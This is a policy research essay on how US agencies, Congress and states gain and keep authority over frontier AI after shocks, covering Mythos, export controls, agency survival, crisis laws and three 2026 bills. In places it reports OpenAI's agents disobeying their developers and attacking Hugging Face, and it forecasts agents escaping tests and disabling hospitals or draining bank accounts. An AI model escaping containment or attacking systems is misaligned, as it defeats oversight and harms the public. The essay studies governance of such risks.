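Historians can also easily find an image afterwards to fit whichever institution gained authority. If the Labour Department had ended up regulating gene splicing, they could say that the technique had become a question of workplace safety. The explanation is convincing only when the image came before the outcome, as it did with Mythos.

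**Legal power** has the best record as an explanation. The NIH could withhold grants, Commerce could send a letter under export law, and California could go to court. Legal power also helps explain why federal agencies did so little about OpenAI's agents, since no existing law clearly fitted the case. In biology, it explains the use of federal research money but not the choice of NIST, which does not control most of that money.

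Existing powers do not explain which institutions gained authority after September 11 or Mythos. In both cases the president or Congress assigned the work, so the institution chosen did not need the power beforehand. The NSA, for example, had no authority over AI developers and still cannot compel them. Existing powers therefore seem to matter most when no higher authority assigns new roles. Explaining authority by existing powers is also partly circular, because an institution that acts quickly on its own must almost by definition already have some power to act.

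Expert staff and facilities predict little about which institutions gain authority after a shock. The NSA is the strongest example of expertise leading to authority, but Commerce's testing centre also had specialists and lost the leading role. The Treasury has to consult other agencies for the technical skills its clearinghouse needs, and the cybersecurity agency CISA received a share of the testing despite its staff cuts. In biology, the Energy Department's laboratories had scientists and secure buildings, but NIST was given the task of checking DNA-screening systems. Britain's AI office hired most of its experts after ministers had created it.

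Technical offices more often supply evidence for someone else's decision. CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the administration cleared it, and the head of the export bureau cited CAISI when he defended the action against Anthropic.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's standing with the president probably explains his department's role after Mythos. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's standing recovered only after his export-control letter, when a senior official told Axios that he was "fixing a problem" and "not being a problem". Using an old power appears to have won him access to the president.

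Access to the president can win an institution a share of the work, but it has not reliably brought binding power over companies. Tom Ridge had easy access to George W. Bush in 2001, but his White House office was still not strong enough. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, the White House kept the response close to the president's advisers and set up a "super intelligence" task force. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, writes that the task force had to reconcile fiercely divided cabinet factions.

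### Agencies that do not want the job

All four explanations assume that institutions want more authority. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who advised the FBI's director in the 1970s, thought this was often wrong. In *The Investigators* (1978), he argued that public executives are mainly motivated by "the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets, new powers" (quoted in The New York Sun).

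Wilson developed the idea in *Bureaucracy* (1989). Agencies form a strong sense of what their work is, he argued, and may resist a new task that conflicts with it even if it brings money. The policy consultant davekasten, reviewing the book, picks out several examples:

- The FBI did not want funding for narcotics investigations, because agents could solve a kidnapping but could never "solve" drug trafficking.
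- The Social Security Administration was proud of sending pensions on time. When it had to judge who was disabled enough for benefits, it missed deadlines and morale collapsed.
- The Agriculture Department tried to give away food stamps, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

This could help explain why no agency fought to oversee AI agents that disobey their developers. Like drug trafficking, the problem has no clear end, and whichever agency takes it on will get the blame for the next incident. But there is no public record of an agency turning the work down, and the lack of a suitable law would also explain why none sought it. Wilson's theory fits the NSA's eagerness better. Its staff already break into computer systems, so studying a model that can do the same is close to their existing work.

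The Treasury's clearinghouse will be a fairer test of Wilson's argument. Coordinating repairs to hospital and water-plant software is far from the department's usual work, so the argument implies that Treasury officials will neglect it or try to pass it on once Bessent leaves.

Davekasten had believed that existing agencies should handle a new threat because they can act fast, but reading Wilson made him wonder whether governments should instead create new agencies whose staff want the job. The Department of Homeland Security shows that merging existing agencies doesn't achieve this, since many of its employees never saw fighting terrorism as their unit's main work.

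### How committees win territory

Congressional committees also compete for jurisdiction. David King, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (1994) that committees gain jurisdiction mainly through everyday decisions about where to send bills, and that the occasional big reforms mostly formalize changes that have already happened. He examined 2,534 hearings of the House Commerce Committee from 1947 to 1990.

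King distinguishes *statutory jurisdiction*, which the chamber's rules list, from *common law jurisdiction*, which rests on precedent. When a bill doesn't clearly belong to one committee, the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, assigns it, usually to the committee with the most relevant expertise. That decision binds later bills on the subject. Committees rarely take settled subjects from each other. Nearly all changes in jurisdiction involve new subjects, or old ones that events have led people to see differently.

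Ambitious members can therefore plan ahead. In 2003 testimony to Congress, *Statement by Professor David C. King*, King advised the House to make its temporary homeland security committee permanent. If members would not change the rules, he suggested aggressively amending the Homeland Security Act so that later bills would still go to that committee.

Executive agencies can also act first and get formal authority later. The NSA was reportedly testing Mythos weeks before the order gave it a role. But CAISI lost the leading role despite nearly two years of testing agreements, probably because agencies have no parliamentarian. A president can ignore both precedent and expertise, so established practice protects a committee much better than it protects an agency.

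Fights over committee jurisdiction can also change what a bill contains. *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes* (de Figueiredo, 2011) presents a model in which legislators sometimes propose a policy they like less in order to win jurisdiction, and these fights generally lead to more moderate laws. The sponsor of an AI bill may likewise choose an agency partly because of which committee oversees it. Senator Mark Warner, who proposed in July that the NSA should receive developers' strongest models, may simply think the agency is best at the work, but he also sits on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees it.

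Both officials and outsiders go venue shopping, taking an issue to whichever institution seems most likely to agree with them. Amazon took its worries about Fable 5 to Bessent at the Treasury, although the government's testers worked at Commerce. People who want stricter rules than the White House does have gone to the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

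Venue shopping explains California's part in the OpenAI case better than technical staff or access to the president does. It predicts that the losing side will look for a new venue, but not which venue will succeed.

### How far seven cases can go

Four of the seven cases took place in the United States under one president, within about eighteen months, and the same few officials appear in most of them. What looks like a general pattern across institutions could therefore be the result of something as particular as a feud between two cabinet members. All seven cases are well known, so shocks that didn't shift authority are probably under-represented.

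The events of 2026 also influenced one another. Lutnick may have sent his letter partly because the June order had sidelined his department. OpenAI had seen Anthropic's models go offline two weeks before it agreed to limit its own launch. CAISI had already lost standing over Mythos when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Mythos, the export controls and the break-in are therefore closer to three episodes of one case than to three independent tests. Anyone scoring the explanations already knows the outcomes, which makes it easier to see a fit. Predictions about future shocks are a stricter test.

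### The next shock

Forecasts in this field deserve modest confidence. Horizon pointed out in June 2026 that few observers six months earlier would have predicted the Treasury's role. Each forecast below assumes a particular kind of shock and a government organised roughly as it was in early December 2026.

A capability shock in biology could come from a supervised trial in which novices, guided by an AI system, complete the difficult steps of making a dangerous pathogen. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, although many others are sceptical. If it does, Horizon expects the offices that usually handle biological incidents to become more prominent.

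The record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that authority would go to the Commerce Department instead. Its export bureau already controls listed pathogens and has stopped an AI model by letter, while the health department has lost staff and its lead role on DNA screening. The first step would most likely be another such letter, or a request that a company obeys because it fears one. Classified testing could then go to the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, which have the right scientists and buildings. This forecast would be wrong if, within six months of the shock, the president or Congress put the health department in charge of testing models for biological risk.

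**Loss of control.** If AI agents again escaped a test and this time disabled a hospital network, the White House task force would be the most likely to claim authority. It would most likely use a stricter version of the voluntary accord that technology executives signed in September. The task force already meets the companies and could announce something within days, whereas no federal agency has a law that clearly fits. It adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December its chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report relayed in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). More states would probably sue.

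This forecast would be wrong if, within six months of the incident, a federal agency gained binding power to inspect unreleased models or demand incident reports. Congress is the most likely source of that power. In July members disagreed about which department should lead, but by December the three most serious bills all proposed a new regulator in Commerce that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by then.

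**Finance.** Suppose an AI agent empties accounts at several banks in one night. The Treasury is the most likely department to claim authority, and bank supervisors would probably issue guidance under existing law, much as British regulators did in response to Mythos. The Treasury has an office that coordinates the financial sector's response to cyber incidents. According to Horizon, the Treasury's AI office has also brought banks, technology firms and regulators together with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal financial regulators. Policy image, legal power and access to the president all favor the Treasury, so this is the safest of the three forecasts. The forecast would be wrong if another department were coordinating the federal response a month after the attack.

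If an attack broke the encryption banks rely on, the NSA would have a strong claim to authority, along with NIST, which writes the government's encryption standards. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the NSA urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

A financial shock could also help distinguish between two of the explanations. If Bessent has left by then and the Treasury still leads, the department's existing role probably mattered more than his standing with the president.

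## Whether authority gained this way lasts and fits later risks

If a wave of bank thefts put the Treasury in charge of AI agents in finance, the department would still have to keep that role once the thefts left the news, and to cope with whatever came next. On a pessimistic view, the brittleness argument, such arrangements usually fail. The argument has five premises:

1. A shock leads officials to define the problem narrowly, as the danger they have just seen.
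2. Authority goes to whichever institution fits that definition.
3. Officials move the authority by a quick instrument, which a successor can easily undo.
4. Attention fades, and so does the pressure to maintain the new arrangement.
5. The next serious risk is of a different kind.

The conclusion is that the new oversight will be brittle, because it will either decay or fail to suit the next danger.

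The argument that oversight might decay is separate from the argument that it might not fit later risks, because the causes differ. Oversight might decay because it relies on instruments that were adopted quickly and because attention fades. It might not fit later risks because it was defined narrowly and the next risk may be different. The claim about who receives the authority adds little, because a mandate limited to hacking would not suit a danger in biology whoever held it.

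It is easy to conclude that oversight created after a shock is rarely durable, because durable oversight must both last and fit later risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new office has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its authority and money for ten years and a 50 per cent chance of suiting the next danger. If the two chances are independent, only 30 per cent of such offices are durable. Offices created without a shock might do no better, so the calculation is evidence about shocks only if reactive oversight is less durable than other oversight.

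### Evidence on the premises

Officials tend to define a problem by the event that alarmed them. The test in Executive Order 14409 measures only hacking skill, and the Department of Homeland Security put terrorism ahead of floods until Hurricane Katrina. But a vaguer alarm can produce a wider mandate. ChatGPT worried people without pointing to any one danger, and the EU's AI Act covers several. The tendency is therefore clearer after a single vivid demonstration, such as Claude Mythos, than after a diffuse alarm.

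The evidence that authority goes to the best-fitting institution is weaker, as the cases of biology and export controls showed.

Measures adopted quickly are easy to undo. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, and Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models after eighteen days. In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, Bailey (2026) uses the Biden order to argue that new presidents revoke governance built on executive orders, but that the technical work survives because both parties need it. The testing centre at Commerce supports this argument, since it outlived the order and kept signing agreements with developers.

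Some institutions that began with a president's signature have also lasted for decades. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, count more than 240 agencies that presidents and their appointees created without a vote in Congress. Congress later passed laws that gave two of them, the Peace Corps and the NSA, a firmer legal basis. An executive order can therefore start a permanent institution, though well-known survivors like these leave out the many agencies that disappeared.

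Authority can also move without an order being repealed. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence took charge of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force in October, while the June order was still in force.

Older cases, such as American crime policy after the late 1960s, give good support to the claim that attention fades. AI has not followed that pattern so far. Two of the strictest bills yet appeared in the same week of December 2026, almost eight months after Mythos, and in a poll described by Hashim and colleagues, voters said they want the next president to support a slowdown in AI. But eight months is a short test, and new incidents kept renewing public interest.

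The next risk came less than six weeks after the president signed the June order, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It differed only partly from the previous one, because the agents were hacking, which is what the order's test measures. The NSA's expertise was also relevant to the cryptography alarm in December.

A narrow office may also suit AI better than it suited terrorism. A single general-purpose model can pose several dangers, so an office that already has access to it can add a test for biological risks or deception without starting again, though it would need different specialists to write the test.

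### How long agencies survive

Most of the agencies that the US government had created since 1946 were gone by 1997. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) puts the share at 62 per cent, and the Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, drawing on the same research, puts it at 59 per cent (251 of 426). An earlier study by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman seemed to confirm the common assumption that agencies never die. He found in 1976 that only 15 per cent of the federal agencies existing in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, though he admitted that his selection was biased.

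Neither number is a good baseline for the argument that authority gained after a shock is brittle. If about three in five new agencies disappear within half a century, the disappearance of one AI office shows little about the effects of shocks. Lewis's total also does not separate agencies created in response to a crisis from the rest, so it cannot show whether those agencies are less likely to last.

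Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main reasons agencies were terminated, and that agencies were at greater risk when their opponents came to power. The US AI Safety Institute fits this pattern, since the new administration changed its name and purpose within five months. The pattern was similar in Britain's parliamentary system. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and an agency's performance against its targets made no difference to its chances of survival.

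An agency's legal origin affects how long it lasts partly through *insulation*, the features that limit a president's control, such as fixed terms for its leaders or a board with members from both parties. Howell and Lewis found that agencies created by executive action have less insulation than those Congress creates. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that insulated agencies last significantly longer. An AI office that rests on an order or a departmental decision is therefore likely to have less insulation and, partly for that reason, to end sooner. Insulation may not explain the whole difference, because an agency needs strong supporters in Congress to get it, and they could also protect the agency in other ways.

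An agency's risk of being closed does not necessarily fall steadily as it ages. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) starts from the idea that politicians take a risk when they create an agency, because it may defy them or do its work badly. They also cannot easily reverse a decision to close it, so they wait to learn more first. An AI testing office might therefore survive a quiet start and face a serious threat of closure years later, after it has missed something important.

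### Reforms that create their own defenders

Agencies also survive because outsiders defend them. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s or 1990s. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, and its own Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, and the article attributes this to its active network of supporters. Four cases is a small sample, but the result fits a broader theory.

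Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, developed that theory in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). He argued that the interests that lose when a law passes will keep trying to reverse it. Reforms last when they break up the institutions that served the old policy and lead companies and citizens to make investments that depend on the new one. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, the airlines rebuilt their networks around the freedom to choose routes, and the board that could have restored the old rules closed. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks but created fewer defenders, and Congress kept its power to grant new breaks and soon used it.

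On this theory, the roughly 100 organisations with early access to advanced models have a reason to defend the scheme, because they would lose a privilege if a future president cancelled the June order. But their interest in early access does not extend to strict tests. DNA companies that already screen their orders and want a law to cover their competitors may be firmer defenders.

### Should crisis laws expire?

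Lawyers who study finance have argued for years about laws made in a crisis. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), by Roberta Romano of Yale, criticises a 2002 law that Congress passed within months of the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It reviews research on the act's main rules for company boards and auditors and finds little reason to think they would improve companies' accounts or performance. Advocates had proposed several of these rules years before the scandals made it possible to pass them.

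Romano later argued more generally that legislators act in a crisis because voters demand it, just when legislators know least about what went wrong. They adopt ready-made proposals, and the American system then makes the resulting mistakes very hard to repeal. She proposes a *sunset clause*, under which a crisis law would expire after a few years unless Congress, knowing more by then, renewed it. She would also let regulators waive rules that turned out badly.

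In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), an article about the law that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis, John Coffee of Columbia University described regulation as rising and falling in a "regulatory sine curve". After a crash, angry investors and taxpayers briefly outweigh the banks. As the anger passes, the public stops watching, because each person has only a small stake. The banks have large stakes and permanent lobbyists, so they win exemptions, delays and smaller budgets for their regulators. An expiry date would also let them kill a good law by blocking its renewal. Coffee thought reformers should get as much as they could after a crisis, since Congress seldom acts against organised interests at any other time.

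Later events gave Coffee some support. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023, though its managers' mistakes did much to cause the failure. Romano can point to the eight years Congress took to exempt small companies from a costly part of Sarbanes-Oxley, which suggests that crisis laws are slow to correct.

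Romano and Coffee disagree mainly about whether keeping a bad rule is worse than losing a good one. Both worries apply strongly to AI. The technology changes so fast that a threshold written today may soon be useless, which supports Romano, but a few very rich companies face a large and scattered public, which supports Coffee. Congress could reduce the conflict by letting thresholds, lists of dangerous skills and emergency orders expire while keeping the office that writes them, its staff and its right to information.

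### The case for acting anyway

The best reply to the brittleness argument is that a narrow mandate can grow, as the US Food and Drug Administration's did. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. The authority gained after these shocks has lasted for generations and covers far more than the hazards that prompted it. The National Institutes of Health similarly extended its gene-splicing rules to gene therapy.

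A similar effort began in Congress in 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to a bill introduced in July. Amending a bill is much easier than starting a new one. But the drug laws also show a drawback of this route, since Congress did not widen the first law until after a second disaster.

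Acting early also builds skills. By the time Mythos appeared, the British AI Security Institute had three years of test results to compare it with, which an office that had waited for a perfect statute would not have had.

Some laws may be worse than none. Bullock wrote in July 2026 that the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but would do more harm than good as written because it would cancel so many state AI laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers could use up Congress's willingness to act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

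Some oversight is therefore better than waiting mainly when it allows for more oversight later. A voluntary testing scheme does, but a weak federal law that prevents states from passing stronger ones does not, and such a law could last a long time for the reasons Romano gives.

### Three bills in late 2026

The three bills that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department were still before Congress on 4 December 2026. None of them would override stronger state laws.

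| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Status | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, released 2 December |
| Who checks models | Private verifiers with a government licence | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
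| Risks | Mass-casualty weapons, serious cyber attacks, crimes by unsupervised AI, loss of control | Dangers of advanced models, judged before release | Unsafe models, harm to third parties, AI that speeds up its own development |
| Main power | Temporary emergency orders | Approval before release | Binding safety standards and power to block release |
| How it could adapt | Officials revise rules and raise thresholds | Officials judge each new model | Officials set standards and limits on growth in capabilities |

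The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it was introduced on 23 July with two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, among the sponsors. The original would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but the revised bill drops that clause. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

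The July version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and duties would increase with a developer's size. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years, would have to give a verifier continuous access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

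The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far below that level, but companies would also have to report any loss of control over a model, and that requirement would probably have covered the break-in. The Secretary could restrict models that a company uses only internally, which the June order's scheme does not cover.

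Under the July version, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would stay outside the law until Congress amended it. The Commerce Secretary would also appoint the under secretary, so the office would have little of the insulation that Lewis found in long-lived agencies.

The MONITOR Act, announced by Schiff's office, would most directly address the criticism that the government already licenses AI models without admitting it (press release, Targeted News Service). It would require approval before developers could release advanced models, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Licensing lets officials consider dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law, but it also gives them the most power to delay harmless products.

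The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November and the draft text two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and says it can adapt as the technology changes. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

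The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, about six months before the next president takes office. The new regulator would therefore face the political turnover that Lewis found so dangerous soon after it started work.

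Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the prospects of all three bills. Each would still need the signature of a president who has preferred voluntary agreements, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Design choices and their costs

A statute is the obvious way to stop the next president from reversing this authority, and its main drawback is that it takes a long time to pass. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the first draft to entry into force, but its rules for general-purpose models then started on time. A smaller step would be to put the existing American testing centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved such a bill, sponsored by Obernolte,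 in June. The bill would also authorise funding, though Congress must vote separately to provide the money. Even with a statute, the centre could still lose staff, as CISA did.

Congress could insulate the regulator from the president, for example by giving its head a fixed term. That would make it harder for a president to bury an unwelcome test result. It would also make it harder to remove an incompetent official, and Lewis warned in his 2004 article that a growing number of insulated agencies weakens a president's ability to manage the government. These drawbacks matter more in an emergency, when people will expect the president to answer for what the regulator does.

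A remit covering several risks directly addresses the problem of authority that fits later risks poorly. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes weapons, hacking and loss of control, would have applied to both the Mythos announcement and the alarms about biology. But every agency whose territory a broad remit overlaps would oppose it, and an office with many duties may perform none of them well. The Department of Homeland Security also formally had a wide remit but put terrorism first, so a broad remit needs separate funds or staff for risks that get less attention.

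How much a testing rule achieves depends on the testing agency's funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, argues that a testing requirement binds companies only in proportion to the agency's capacity, because the agency has to keep pace with every release. It also suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The best case supporting the importance of funding is Britain's multi-year budget for its institute, although a later government could still cut it. Protected budgets reduce legislators' control over spending and may preserve work that no longer matters. Fees from AI companies would avoid annual budget fights but make the regulator dependent on the firms it regulates.

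Public reporting lets outsiders notice when an office is decaying or missing a danger. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what standards a model had to meet before release. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which officials use secret rules to give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. The gene-splicing committee is a good precedent because it debated its proposals in public while it loosened them. The main drawbacks are that detailed results can help attackers and that companies may share less if they expect embarrassment.

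Independent checks can replace some public disclosure where secrecy is necessary. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for dangerous models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres with secure buildings, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that the standards agency NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The assessments would take time and money, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already work for the government. They don't depend on AI companies, but they may hesitate to criticise the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and pays for much of their work.

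Scheduled review puts Romano's proposal into practice. Congress set expiry dates for several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that power was about to expire in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection before renewing the rest. The deadline forced a vote that members might otherwise have avoided. Earlier renewals had passed with much less change, so a deadline works best when the public already knows how a power is being used. Deadlines also carry the risk that Coffee described, and companies may delay investing in compliance with a law that could soon expire.

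Lawmakers can require a review without setting a law to expire. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight within 360 days, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, liked that the bill pushed Congress to plan ahead. The requirement is a small burden, but Congress can easily ignore a report. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act prefer to let independent verifiers adapt. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" would not work. Verifiers can update their methods faster than Congress can amend a law, but companies that choose and pay their own verifier may pick a lenient one.

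Plans prepared before a shock save time when officials have little of it. Earthquake specialists and the biologists of the 1970s both gained from having proposals ready. But preparation takes staff away from current work, and a plan for the wrong crisis may be useless, as Leicht fears. Romano's criticism also applies, since Sarbanes-Oxley consisted partly of proposals whose supporters had been waiting for an opportunity.

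Emergency procedures avoid some of this difficulty because they do not require anyone to guess the danger. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order against a model would end after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which would prevent a repeat of the June export-control letter on those grounds. But if the Secretary were slow or unwilling to act, no other department could step in.
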